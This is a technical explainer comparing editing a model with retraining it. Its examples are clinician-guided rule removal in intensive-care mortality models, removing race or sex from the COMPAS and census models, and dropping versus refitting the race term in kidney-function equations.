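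The computer first fits many small decision trees and turns each path through a tree into a rule. A rule might cover patients who are over 75, have a systolic blood pressure below 80 and respond poorly to speech or touch. Logistic regression then gives each rule a weight, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. This left 126 rules.

Fifteen clinicians saw each rule with a description of the patients it covered. They judged on a five-point scale whether those patients had a lower or higher risk of death than the whole group, without seeing how many had died. On average, they took 41 minutes. Gennatas and colleagues ranked the rules from lowest to highest risk twice, once by the clinicians' average answer and once by the actual death rate, and calculated

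disagreement = rank by death rate − rank by clinicians

The largest difference, −49, means that the clinicians ranked a rule 49 positions higher in risk than its rank based on the records. The two rankings generally agreed, so the researchers focused on the rules where they differed most.

One of these rules covered patients with very low scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how well a person responds. The clinicians considered these patients gravely ill, but relatively few had died, because many intubated patients were recorded with the lowest possible score. These patients have a breathing tube in the windpipe and often cannot be assessed. Among patients with low scores who were not intubated, 28% died, compared with 19% of intubated patients. Here too, two different groups are at the same point on the scale, so editing the model's score for that point could not be right for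 both.

The clinicians also expected patients with high oxygen ratios to do better than they did. Two of the rules in question began at ratios of about 337 and 342, just above 332.6, the average filled in for patients whose ratio had not been measured. The rules therefore excluded those patients, 94% of whom were not intubated. Among patients with a measured ratio, about 60% were intubated. Of the patients with a ratio above 337, 13% of those who were intubated died, compared with 4.6% of the others. Intubation was not among the 17 features, so the oxygen ratio served partly as a proxy for it in these rules.

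Gennatas and colleagues credit Caruana and Tan with telling them about the imputed oxygen ratios. The clinicians' answers showed the researchers where to look but did not by themselves reveal the cause of either problem. The researchers then used a newer version of the data to find out who had been intubated.

Disagreement can also mean that the clinicians are wrong. They overestimated the risk for patients over 80 whose other measurements were good, and underestimated the danger of high urea and bilirubin levels, which other studies have linked to death. Automatically siding with the clinicians would remove some true and useful patterns.

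### Removing rules and refitting the weights

Gennatas and colleagues used the disagreements to build new models in two ways. The "hard" version deletes the rules with the greatest disagreement and fits the weights of the others again. The "soft" version keeps every rule but makes it costly to give a disputed rule a large weight. In its general form, it minimises

prediction error + λ · sum of (disagreement / spread of the clinicians' answers) · (size of the rule's weight)

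Here the disagreement is taken as an absolute value. If the clinicians' answers vary widely, the spread is large, so the penalty is small. λ sets how much weight the clinicians' answers get relative to the data, and at zero they have no effect.

This is closer to plain retraining than to editing. The clinicians influence which rules the model uses, but the computer fits all the weights to the same faulty records. The remaining rules can therefore still reflect intubation, which Gennatas and colleagues could predict from the other features with 97% accuracy.

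The researchers tested the models on three groups of patients. Deleting disputed rules lowered the AUC on MIMIC-II patients held out from training, but raised it on the two groups from MIMIC-III, a later release. One of these groups contained the same patients as MIMIC-II, with many values extracted again from the raw records, and the other contained new patients treated from 2008 to 2012. However, the AUC fell again when the researchers kept only the 53 rules with the least disagreement, probably because the model had become too simple.

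The corrected models also needed less training data. With only the less disputed rules, accuracy on the re-extracted records stopped improving after about 400 training patients, compared with about 800 with all the rules. This advantage disappeared when the researchers both trained and tested on MIMIC-III.

The new patients are the better test, since the re-extracted records include some patients used for training. But they all came from one hospital, which changed its record-keeping software in 2008. The improvement could come from better medical knowledge, from rules that depend less on the old software, or from both. Gennatas and colleagues note that choosing how many rules to delete requires a separate dataset that differs from the training data, because ordinary cross-validation would tend to select a model that doesn't use the clinicians' input.

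The researchers do not report the most informative comparison, which would be with a model retrained on repaired data. Repairing the data would mean correcting the coma scores, marking the missing oxygen ratios and adding intubation as a feature. The retrained model would not have to discard everything in the disputed rules. The clinicians' answers would still have been valuable, because without them the researchers might not have known what to repair.

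### A second trial with children

*Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to children on ventilators. Its model predicts whether a child will come off the ventilator successfully 12 hours later. The researchers trained it in one intensive-care unit and tested it there and in a second unit of the same health system. Twenty-five clinicians, including nurses and respiratory therapists, judged the model's 46 rules.

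The best corrected model left out the three most disputed rules. Its AUC was 0.814 in the first unit, compared with 0.817 for the original model, and 0.799 in the second, compared with 0.791. Digitale and colleagues say that the improvement is unlikely to matter clinically. It may also be slightly exaggerated, because they had no separate dataset for model selection and chose the best of the seven corrected models by its results on the test data.

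The most disputed rule covered children who had been on a ventilator for exactly 12 hours. In the training data, none of them came off it successfully in the period the model predicts, but the clinicians thought their chances were good. Digitale and colleagues suspect that the 12-hour figure misled the clinicians, who may have pictured children about to be taken off the ventilator. But 20% of this group came off successfully in the first unit's test data and 40% did in the second unit, so the clinicians may have been closer to the truth than the training data.

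Unlike Gennatas and colleagues, Digitale and colleagues found no major faults in the data. But their label counts a child whom nobody tried to take off the ventilator the same way as a child for whom the attempt failed, and the rankings could not fix this. The researchers acknowledge that their model therefore mainly predicts when clinicians decide to make the attempt, not whether an earlier attempt would have succeeded.

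## Reoffending and income: what happens when race or sex is removed

In the intensive-care data, the oxygen ratio was partly a proxy for intubation, which the dataset did not record. Datasets about defendants, borrowers and workers often do record race and sex, and developers have to decide whether a model may use them. The effect of removing such a feature depends on how the other features correlate with it and on whether the developer edits the model or retrains it.

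Chang and colleagues examined this with two public datasets. One describes 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, of whom 45.5% reoffended. It is called COMPAS, after a commercial risk score, but Chang and colleagues trained their own models on it, using six features including race, sex, age and the number of earlier offences. The other is the 1994 census data on who earned more than $50,000, which Kaur and colleagues also used. Chang and colleagues wanted to compare algorithms, not to advise courts or employers, so any harm from these models is only potential.

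### Equally accurate models that disagree about race

On the COMPAS data, the greedy version of the EBM has an AUC of 0.745, and its chart for race is nearly flat. A GAM made of splines has an AUC of 0.743 and shows a strong effect of race. The difference of 0.002 is far smaller than the variation between random splits of the data, which is about 0.015, so it is too small to justify picking the EBM and concluding that race doesn't matter.

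The models also assign different effects to the length of a defendant's jail stay. One GAM shows no effect, while the spline's curve climbs steeply, probably because few defendants had long stays.

In a 2020 version of the paper, Chang and colleagues compared the race charts of five other algorithms, including the standard EBM. Each racial group's contribution had the same sign in all five charts and differed only in size, so the greedy model's flat chart is the exception.

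A greedy algorithm can produce a flat chart for race even when race predicts the outcome. Suppose Black defendants in the data have more recorded earlier offences on average. The algorithm starts with the most useful feature, the number of earlier offences, and raises the scores of people with many. Because Black defendants are overrepresented in this group, this accounts for part of the difference in reoffending between racial groups. The remaining difference may be too small for the algorithm ever to select race as the best next feature, so training ends with a steeper curve for earlier offences and a flat one for race. The standard EBM makes this less likely because it updates the features in turn.

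Chang and colleagues say there is no easy way to tell which model is closer to the true causes. They prefer the standard EBM for finding bias because it at least shows an effect that a person can investigate.

### Deleting a term compared with refitting

A model with two features shows how editing differs from retraining. Let x1 be the sensitive feature and x2 a correlated one, both measured from their averages so that no intercept is needed:

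y = b1·x1 + b2·x2

Let d be the slope of x1 on x2, the average change in x1 when x2 rises by one unit. Then

x1 = d·x2 + r

where r is the part of x1 that a straight line in x2 cannot predict. Substituting this into the first equation gives

y = (b2 + b1·d)·x2 + b1·r

Setting b1 to zero leaves the slope of x2 at b2. Dropping x1 and refitting by least squares makes that slope b2 + b1·d, because r is uncorrelated with x2 and ends up in the error. Refitting therefore moves part of the effect of x1 into the slope of its proxy, x2, unless b1 or d is zero.

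Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, gives an invented example in which prejudice lowers immigrants' monthly salaries by 500:

salary = 1,000 + 100·(years of education) − 500·(immigrant)

The data describe five immigrants with an average of 4 years of education and five natives with an average of 6.6. The slope of the immigrant feature on education is about −0.056, so refitting without it adds (−500)·(−0.056), or 28, to the slope for education:

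salary = 602 + 128·(years of education)

The model now adds 128 for each year of education, although the true figure is 100. It predicts too low an income for people with little education, who are mostly immigrants. More data of the same kind would not correct the extra 28, because it is not due to chance.

Žliobaitė recommends training the model with the sensitive feature and then replacing its term with a constant, for example its average contribution. Deleting a term from a GAM does exactly this, because the terms are centred. In the example, the average contribution is −250, which leaves

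salary = 750 + 100·(years of education)

As with other unwanted patterns, someone choosing by accuracy would pick the refitted model. Its root-mean-square error on the recorded salaries is 231, compared with 250 for the edited one.

For models that predict yes-or-no outcomes on the log-odds scale, the formula is only approximate, but correlated features can still pick up the effect of a removed feature when the model is refitted. The same choice between deleting a term and refitting arose in medicine, for a kidney-function equation that included race.

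### When the proxy already holds the effect

The edit worked in the salary example because training had assigned the whole −500 to the immigrant feature. If a greedy algorithm had learned the 128 slope for education and a flat immigrant term, deleting that term would have changed nothing.

An extreme case is a dataset with two identical copies of a feature, whose combined effect is 1. Training can split this effect between them in any proportion without changing the model's predictions.

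| How training splits the effect | Effect left after deleting the original's term | Effect left after refitting without the original |
|---|---|---|
| All on the original | 0 | 1 |
| Half on each | 0.5 | 1 |
| All on the copy | 1 | 1 |

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) points out that lasso regression, which favours models with few features, may give a coefficient of zero to either copy. An editor who deletes the original could therefore remove the whole effect or none of it, depending on which copy training happened to keep.

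The same paper discusses looking for proxies by training the model with and without the sensitive feature and checking whether its use of another feature changes. If the curve for earlier offences becomes steeper when race is removed, that feature has probably taken over some of race's effect. But this check can fail with a greedy algorithm, because if the first model's chart for race is already flat, removing race changes nothing, and the check won't detect earlier offences as a proxy even if they are one.

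A developer can also train a separate model to predict race from the other features. If it predicts race accurately, a flat chart for race is weak evidence that race doesn't affect the original model's predictions, although this test doesn't measure how much of race's effect comes through the other features.

### Removing race and sex from the EBMs

Chang and colleagues removed race or sex from the standard EBM and measured the change in cross-entropy loss. Cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so lower is better. The group sizes below are for the whole datasets.

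| Data and removed feature | Group | Number of people | Loss before | Loss after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | Everyone | 6,172 | 0.586 | 0.587 | +0.10% |
| COMPAS, race | Black defendants | 3,175 | 0.591 | 0.591 | +0.06% |
| COMPAS, race | White defendants | 2,103 | 0.590 | 0.590 | −0.01% |
| COMPAS, race | Asian defendants | 31 | 0.470 | 0.498 | +6.08% |
| Census, sex | Everyone | 32,561 | 0.265 | 0.271 | +2.34% |
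| Census, sex | Women | 10,771 | 0.152 | 0.161 | +5.78% |
| Census, sex | Men | 21,790 | 0.321 | 0.326 | +1.54% |

It is unclear whether these results come from editing or retraining. Chang and colleagues write that they removed the feature "from EBM", which forced the model to be sparser. This suggests retraining, but they never say they refitted the model. The census result hints at editing instead. The census data include a relationship field with values such as "husband" and "wife", so a retrained model could recover the sex of many married people and would probably lose less accuracy than was reported. The figures therefore can't show whether editing or retraining is better.

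The result for Asian defendants is also very uncertain. Each test set contained 15% of the data, or about five Asian defendants. If the model raised the predicted risk of one of the five from 30% to 40%, and that person did not reoffend, the group's average loss would rise by about 0.03, as much as the whole reported increase. Chang and colleagues repeated the split five times, but always with the same 31 Asian defendants, and they give no margin of error for the groups. Removing sex from the COMPAS model lowered the loss for Native Americans by 5.32%, but the data include only 11 of them, so this could easily be chance as well.

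The census data give somewhat better evidence that removing race can affect small groups most. Removing it raised the loss on these data by 0.15% overall but by 5.61% for the 311 people in the American Indian and Eskimo group.

The figures for women and men are based on thousands of people. Few women in the data earned more than $50,000, so their incomes are easier to predict, and the model remains much more accurate for them than for men. The 5.78% increase in loss for women looks large partly because their starting loss was small. The absolute increase was about 0.009 for women and 0.005 for men.

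A higher loss also doesn't necessarily mean that women are worse off. The model predicts incomes from 1994, when women earned less on average. Without the sex term, it probably overestimates some women's incomes, which could help them if a lender used the predictions. In the COMPAS data, however, overestimating a defendant's risk could lead to detention. Both kinds of error raise the loss, so it cannot show whom a change would harm.

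### Why accuracy changes unevenly

Removing a feature lowers accuracy if the feature holds information that the others lack. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that accuracy can fall even when the feature adds no information. Their theory covers linear models with more features than training examples, where many different sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. They assume that training picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

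In one of their examples, the outcome and the spurious feature s both depend on the same three features:

y = 2·z1 + 2·z2 + 2·z3

s = z1 + 2·z2 − 2·z3

The only training example has z1 = 1 and z2 = z3 = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Without s, the model gives z1 a weight of 2 and ignores the other features. With s, it gives z1 and s a weight of 1 each, which fits equally well and has a smaller sum of squares (2 instead of 4). Its predictions are then

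z1 + s = 2·z1 + 2·z2 − 2·z3

In the model with s, the weight for z2 happens to be right, but the weight for z3 has the wrong sign. For a person with z1 = z2 = 1 and z3 = 0, the true outcome is 4, and the model predicts 4 with s and 2 without it. For a person with z1 = z3 = 1 and z2 = 0, the true outcome is also 4, but the model predicts 0 with s and 2 without it. Removing s therefore makes predictions less accurate for people who differ in z2 and more accurate for people who differ in z3.

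Khani and Liang prove that removing the feature s may not reduce the error even when the dataset is balanced, meaning that s and y are independent. So after rebalancing or reweighting data to reduce bias, one still has to decide whether to remove the feature.

They also trained a neural network on 1,000 celebrity photographs to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. Retraining without earrings lowered average accuracy from 83.5% to 82.5%. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 84.1% for people wearing both lipstick and earrings, but rose from 33.3% to 59.1% for people wearing only earrings, a large improvement in worst-group accuracy. When the model could use both earrings and hair colour, removing hair colour made it rely more on earrings, and accuracy for the earrings-only group fell from 37.0% to 33.3%.

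In another experiment, Khani and Liang used logistic regression to detect toxic comments, then hid 17 identity words, such as "gay" and "Chinese", and retrained the model. Accuracy rose by 19 percentage points for harmless comments containing "gay" but fell by 40 points for toxic ones. Some of this fall may reflect biased labels, because annotators had sometimes marked a comment as toxic merely for calling someone gay.

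Khani and Liang suggest recovering the lost accuracy with unlabelled data. The model that uses the spurious feature labels new examples, and a model without the feature then trains on these labels. In the lipstick experiment, this restored average accuracy to 83.2% and kept most of the gain for the earrings-only group. In their linear theory, however, the new model rebuilds the spurious feature from the others and makes exactly the same predictions as the old one, so removing a race column this way would not change any decisions.

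Their theory does not explain the COMPAS result, because that model has thousands of training examples and only six features. Later work on smaller models found that keeping a sensitive feature can also hurt some groups. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, trained logistic regression models to detect sleep apnoea with and without sex and age group. Including both lowered the overall error from 20.4% to 19.4% and the error for women under 30 from 38.1% to 26.8%. But it raised the error for women over 60 from 19.3% to 21.9% and for men under 30 from 23.9% to 26.7%.

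These groups are also small, with 123 and 49 people, but the cause is plausible. The model has one term for sex and separate terms for age group, so it can't represent an effect of age that differs between men and women. A GAM could include a pair term for age and sex. Suriyakumar and colleagues propose training one extra model without the group features and checking whether any group would do better with it. If a group would, the developer could use that model for it.

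### The dispute over keeping the feature

Some researchers drop the sensitive column and also remove information about it from the other features before training. *An algorithm for removing sensitive information* (2017) and *Removing the influence of a group variable in high-dimensional predictive modelling* (2018) both do this with the COMPAS data, so that predicted risks have similar distributions across racial groups. In the salary example, a simple version subtracts the group's average education from each person's education. The table compares the resulting model with the others.

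| Model | Immigrants' average | Natives' average | Immigrant with 4 years of education | Native with 4 years of education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original salary rule | 900 | 1,660 | 900 | 1,400 |
| Immigrant term deleted | 1,150 | 1,410 | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| Refitted without the immigrant feature | 1,114 | 1,446 | 1,114 | 1,114 |
| Trained on adjusted education | 1,280 | 1,280 | 1,280 | 1,020 |

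People who want equal treatment would reject the last model because it assigns different incomes to two people with the same education. In the simplest version of their view, an algorithm is fair if it does not explicitly use protected attributes. *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (2026) calls this fairness through unawareness. Both the edited and the refitted model meet this standard. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) describes a similar consensus among US lawyers and reports that all commonly used predictive algorithms exclude race.

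The objection to excluding race is that its proxies remain. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes a stricter rule that also removes features highly correlated with race. But Yang and Dobbie argue that nearly all inputs correlate with race, so excluding every correlated feature would leave almost nothing to predict with. They propose two statistical methods that instead eliminate the direct and proxy effects of race. In tests on New York City pretrial data, both would have substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained, compared with commonly used algorithms. *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) likewise reports that a model can avoid proxy effects and still predict better than one that excludes the contentious features.

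By another standard, based on causal reasoning, it matters why a feature predicts the outcome. If education makes people more productive, an employer can defend paying 100 for each year of it, but the extra 28 in the refitted model comes only from prejudice. This favours training with the sensitive feature and then deleting its term, provided training has correctly separated the effect of education from that of the sensitive feature.

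The difficulty is deciding which effects are legitimate. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) counts a feature as a proxy if it correlates with a protected class and causally influences the model's output. Education meets both conditions even in the edited model, so someone still has to justify using it. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) describes the same problem with zip codes, which may carry information about race as well as relevant information. In the COMPAS data, the number of earlier offences could reflect both a defendant's behaviour and how heavily the police patrolled the neighbourhood. Deleting the race term leaves both influences in the model, and no one can separate them using the data alone.

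A third group of critics judges a model by its errors. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who were not re-arrested, the commercial COMPAS score had wrongly marked 45% of Black defendants and 24% of white defendants as future reoffenders. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that its predictions were equally accurate for both groups.

Both claims can be true when the groups have different re-arrest rates. Suppose police re-arrest 500 of 1,000 people in one group and 300 of 1,000 in another. A model marks 500 people in the first group as high risk, and 350 of them are re-arrested. It marks 300 in the second, and 210 of them are re-arrested. In both groups, 70% of the people it marks are re-arrested. But among people who are not re-arrested, it wrongly marks 30% of the first group (150 of 500) and only 13% of the second (90 of 700).

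Removing race may narrow such a gap without closing it. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) compared models with and without race for patients taking medication for opioid addiction. Removing race lowered the boosted-tree model's AUC only from 0.689 to 0.688. The model's false-positive rate, the share of patients without the predicted outcome whom it wrongly flagged as having it, fell from 57% to 47% for Black patients and rose from 30% to 32% for white patients, which together narrowed the gap from 27 to 16 percentage points.

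Developers who want equal error rates might close the rest of the gap by using a different cut-off for each group, but this would violate equal treatment. Under either standard, developers need to record race or sex to check their model, even if the model is not allowed to use it.

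## Kidney function: deleting the race term compared with refitting the equation

The COMPAS and census results don't show whether deleting a sensitive term works better than retraining without it. Research on kidney function has compared the two directly. For years, many US laboratories estimated kidney function with an equation that raised the result by 15.9% if the patient was Black. The equation guided decisions across the country, and there is evidence that it delayed Black patients' access to transplants. In *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021) tested one version with the race term deleted and another refitted without race, checking each against directly measured kidney function.

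### The 2009 equation

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of fluid that the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Doctors give it in millilitres per minute for a standard body surface of 1.73 square metres. A rate below 60 is one sign of chronic kidney disease. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that patients in the US can start building up waiting time for a transplant when the rate falls to about 20. Measuring the rate requires infusing a chemical into the blood and tracking how fast the kidneys clear it, which is impractical in routine care. Laboratories therefore usually estimate the rate from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly.

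The Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published this equation in 2009:

estimated GFR = 141 × min(S/κ, 1)^a × max(S/κ, 1)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.018 (if female) × 1.159 (if Black)

S is the creatinine level in milligrams per decilitre, κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and a is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men. Because of the min and max terms, the estimate falls gently as creatinine rises towards κ and steeply above it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the equation is a small GAM, and a person can read off each term's effect. For example, the estimate falls by about 7% for every ten years of age.

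The multiplier of 1.159 came from fitting the equation by least squares to the measured rates of 8,254 people in ten studies, 2,601 of whom were Black. Black participants had more creatinine in their blood, on average, than other participants with the same measured rate, so without a race term the equation would have underestimated their kidney function. Race was thus a proxy for something that raised creatinine but was not in the equation.

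The race term was a crude proxy. An earlier equation, from 1999, raised Black patients' results by about 21%, according to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* reports that only 187 of the 1,628 patients whose data were used to develop that equation were Black, and that study staff assigned race without explicit criteria, probably by looking at skin colour.

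The 2009 data included many more Black participants, but they were not a representative sample. Prospective kidney donors, who are usually healthy, made up 17.0% of the non-Black participants and 2.7% of the Black ones. Diabetes was more common among the non-Black participants (37.3% against 11.4%). Some of the multiplier may therefore reflect how the ten studies recruited people. The paper that introduced the equation, *A new equation to estimate glomerular filtration rate*, lists the limited number of participants from racial and ethnic minorities as a limitation.

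### One patient, three estimates

The edited version of the equation drops the 1.159 multiplier and keeps everything else, so it calculates Black patients' estimates the same way as other patients'. Some institutions had already made this change on their own. For the refitted version, Inker and colleagues retrained the model. They fitted the same kind of equation to the same 8,254 people but left out race.

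For a 55-year-old Black man with a creatinine level of 3.5, S/κ is 3.5/0.9, or 3.889. The three versions give

original: 141 × 3.889^−1.209 × 0.9929^55 × 1.159 = 21.4

race term deleted: 141 × 3.889^−1.209 × 0.9929^55 = 18.4

refitted without race: 142 × 3.889^−1.200 × 0.9938^55 = 19.8

Under the original equation, this man cannot yet build up waiting time, although a non-Black man of the same age with the same blood test result can. If his estimate falls by 2 a year, he has to wait another eight months to start. Either correction lets him start now.

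The table adds a non-Black man of the same age, and two men whose kidneys work better.

| 55-year-old man | Original | Race term deleted | Refitted without race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, creatinine 3.5 | 21.4 | 18.4 | 19.8 |
| Non-Black, creatinine 3.5 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 19.8 |
| Black, creatinine 1.35 | 67.6 | 58.4 | 62.0 |
| Non-Black, creatinine 1.35 | 58.4 | 58.4 | 62.0 |

At the lower creatinine level, deleting the race term moves the Black man's estimated kidney function below 60, the cut-off for kidney disease. Refitting the equation leaves his estimate above 60 but also raises the non-Black man's estimate above it, so the non-Black man may lose a diagnosis he already has.

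### Errors against measured kidney function

Inker and colleagues tested the three versions on 4,050 people from 12 studies, 579 of them Black. In the table below, a plus sign means the estimate was too high, and brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Equation | Median error, Black participants | Median error, non-Black participants | Within 30% of measured rate, Black | Within 30% of measured rate, non-Black |
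|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +3.7 (1.8 to 5.4) | +0.5 (0.0 to 0.9) | 85.1% (82.2 to 87.9) | 89.5% (88.5 to 90.4) |
| Race term deleted | −7.1 (−8.8 to −5.9) | +0.5 (0.0 to 0.9) | 86.4% (83.4 to 89.1) | 89.5% (88.5 to 90.4) |
| Refitted without race | −3.6 (−5.5 to −1.8) | +3.9 (3.4 to 4.4) | 87.2% (84.5 to 90.0) | 86.5% (85.4 to 87.6) |

The original equation overestimates Black patients' kidney function, but deleting the race term makes the equation underestimate it by more. Refitting the equation halves that underestimate but produces an error of about the same size for non-Black patients. The gap between the two groups' errors is 7.6 under both corrections, compared with 3.2 in the opposite direction under the original equation.

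The equations rank differently by the share of estimates within 30% of the measured rate. For Black participants, the refitted version does best and the original worst, though the intervals overlap. One reason may be that this measure allows proportionally larger underestimates than overestimates. An estimate can be as low as 0.7 times the measured rate, a 1.43-fold difference, but no higher than 1.3 times the measured rate. An equation that tends to estimate slightly low will therefore score better than one that tends to estimate slightly high.

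The test data include few of the patients for whom transplant decisions matter most. Only 14 of the 579 Black participants had a measured rate below 30, and the average was 84. The median errors mostly reflect accuracy for people with fairly healthy kidneys, so they cannot be used to determine which version is most accurate near the transplant cut-off of 20.

### Why the two corrections spread the error differently

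Suppose the original multiplier was exactly right. On the log scale it adds ln(1.159), or 0.148, for Black patients and nothing for others. An equation without race has to give everyone the same constant, k, in place of this term. If the other coefficients stay the same, then

error for Black patients = k − 0.148

error for non-Black patients = k

The difference between the groups is 0.148 for any value of k. Deletion sets k to zero, so all of the error is in Black patients' estimates. Least squares sets k to the average of the removed term over the training data, because that minimizes the total squared error. Since 31.5% of the participants were Black, k would be 0.315 × 0.148, or about 0.046, and everyone's estimate would be 4.8% higher than after deletion.

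Refitting also shifts the other coefficients, as in the salary example. Black participants were older on average (53 versus 44), so the refitted equation lowers the estimate less for age. For a non-Black man with a creatinine level of 0.9, refitting raises the estimate by about 8% at age 80 but only 2.5% at age 20.

Most of the difference between the corrections, however, does not depend on refitting. Unlike the terms of an EBM, the kidney equation's race term was not centred. Its value for non-Black patients was 1, and deleting the term applied that value to everybody instead of the average. Deleting the term and then multiplying all estimates by 1.048 would give the man with a creatinine level of 3.5 an estimate of 19.3, which is much closer to the refitted equation's 19.8 than to the 18.4 from deletion alone. Inker and colleagues do not test this version, but it would have spread the error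 between the groups without refitting.

Reweighting the training data by varying the share of Black participants from 0 to 100% moved the error from one group to the other, but the gap between the groups stayed the same. Reweighting helps when the remaining features contain the information a model needs, but creatinine, age and sex do not contain it.

### Why the US task force chose refitting

The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force in July 2020. According to the American Society of Nephrology (2021), it worked for ten months and narrowed 26 approaches to five. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* lists the six criteria the task force used to compare them: accuracy against measured rates, availability of the laboratory tests, ease of adoption, diversity of the people behind the equation, consequences for care and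 research, and whether the approach put patients first.

The task force recommended that all US laboratories switch to the refitted equation immediately. Its report, *A Unifying Approach for GFR Estimation*, gives four reasons: the equation does not use race, it was developed with data from a diverse group of people, its possible harms do not fall disproportionately on any one group, and every laboratory could adopt it immediately. The third reason is the equation's main advantage over deleting the race term, which puts nearly all the new error on Black patients. Four of the researchers who developed the refitted equation, including Inker, sat on the task force, so its recommendation was not independent.

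If accuracy had been the only criterion, a smaller multiplier might have been the best choice. Interpolating between the results with and without the race term suggests that a multiplier of about 1.10 would have brought the median error for Black participants close to zero in the test data. But the task force wanted to remove race from the calculation entirely.

There are good arguments for removing the race term. AACC's *Why should we eliminate the Black race coefficient from eGFR equations* points out that race is a social category without a biological basis, and that an overestimate can keep patients from specialist care and transplants. A yes-or-no term also cannot describe everyone. According to guidance from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the transplant system, programs may have applied the race factor to candidates registered with several races. Two people with the same ancestry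 could then get different results depending on how their race was recorded.

Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, defends the original equation, arguing that it led to the same treatment recommendations for Black and non-Black patients with the same measured rate. The corrections use a different standard of equal treatment: they give the same estimate to patients with the same creatinine level. As long as creatinine relates differently to kidney function in the two groups, no equation based on creatinine can meet both standards.

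Williams also objects to the effect of refitting on non-Black adults, citing a projection that 5.51 million of them would no longer count as having kidney disease. Inker and colleagues project a smaller drop, from 25.17 million non-Black adults with the disease to 22.02 million, and a rise from 4.56 million to 5.18 million among Black adults. Some of those who lose the diagnosis may miss treatment or receive drugs that are unsafe for people with weak kidneys.

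Deletion avoids this because it changes nothing for non-Black patients. It would further raise the number of Black adults with a diagnosis, to 5.65 million. Someone who thinks late diagnosis is the worse mistake could therefore prefer deletion, much as the physician who edited the sepsis model preferred false alarms. But Inker and colleagues warn that underestimating kidney function can also lead to overdiagnosis and to patients losing access to drugs that doctors avoid when kidney function is low.

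Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021) also found that leaving race out of creatinine equations made them less accurate in 1,248 adults with chronic kidney disease. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* reports that the errors remained after Hsu and colleagues accounted for several other influences on creatinine.

European laboratories have good reason to weigh these arguments differently, since fewer of their patients are Black. *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes, reports that the European federation for laboratory medicine still supports the 2009 equation, but with the race term deleted, the option US experts decided against. This keeps estimates accurate for most European patients, but estimates for Black Europeans may be too low if the American results apply to them.

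### Measuring cystatin C

The task force's second recommendation was to make more use of cystatin C, a protein that the kidneys also filter from the blood. Its level varies much less with race than creatinine's does at a given measured filtration rate, and the standard equation based on it never had a race term. Inker and colleagues also tested that equation and three that combine cystatin C and creatinine.

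| Equation | Median error, Black participants | Median error, non-Black participants | Within 30%, Black | Within 30%, non-Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cystatin C alone | +0.1 (−1.6 to 1.5) | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.2) | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| Both markers, with race | +2.5 (1.2 to 3.7) | +0.6 (0.2 to 0.9) | 88.6% | 92.4% |
| Both markers, race term deleted | −3.4 (−4.5 to −1.5) | +0.6 (0.2 to 0.9) | 90.8% | 92.4% |
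| Both markers, refitted without race | −0.1 (−1.6 to 0.9) | +2.9 (2.5 to 3.3) | 90.5% | 90.8% |

Estimates from cystatin C alone have almost no median error in either group, but individually they are no more reliable than estimates from the creatinine equations. Equations that combine creatinine and cystatin C do better because the two markers have partly different sources of error. Even after refitting without race, the combined equation's estimates are within 30% of the measured rate for more Black and more non-Black participants than the original creatinine equation's estimates were with race.

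Adding the second marker also makes race less useful. The race multiplier in the combined equation is 1.080, which on the log scale is about half the effect of the 1.159 in the single-marker equation. One would expect this drop if race had been standing in for missing information about the patient, although Inker and colleagues caution that the two equations came from different datasets.

Measuring cystatin C can matter a great deal for individual patients. Two 55-year-old men with a creatinine level of 3.5 would both get 19.8 from the refitted creatinine equation. If one has a cystatin C level of 2.6 milligrams per litre and the other 3.0, the refitted combined equation, which does not use race, gives them 20.8 and 18.6.

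The practical obstacle is that laboratories routinely measure creatinine, but in 2021 few measured cystatin C, and Inker and colleagues called for faster and cheaper tests. The evidence is also thin for some patients. Inker and colleagues' studies covered only outpatients without other serious illnesses, and *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer* notes that the data used to develop such equations typically excluded people with cancer.

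### Returning lost waiting time

A new equation helps patients tested from now on, but it doesn't correct the queue positions that old results have already determined. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US transplant system, banned race-based estimates in June 2022, but Black patients already on the list kept their late starting dates. OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* describes the remedy, which took effect on 5 January 2023. Kidney programs had to identify Black candidates who would have qualified earlier under a race-neutral calculation and request that their waiting time start from that earlier date.

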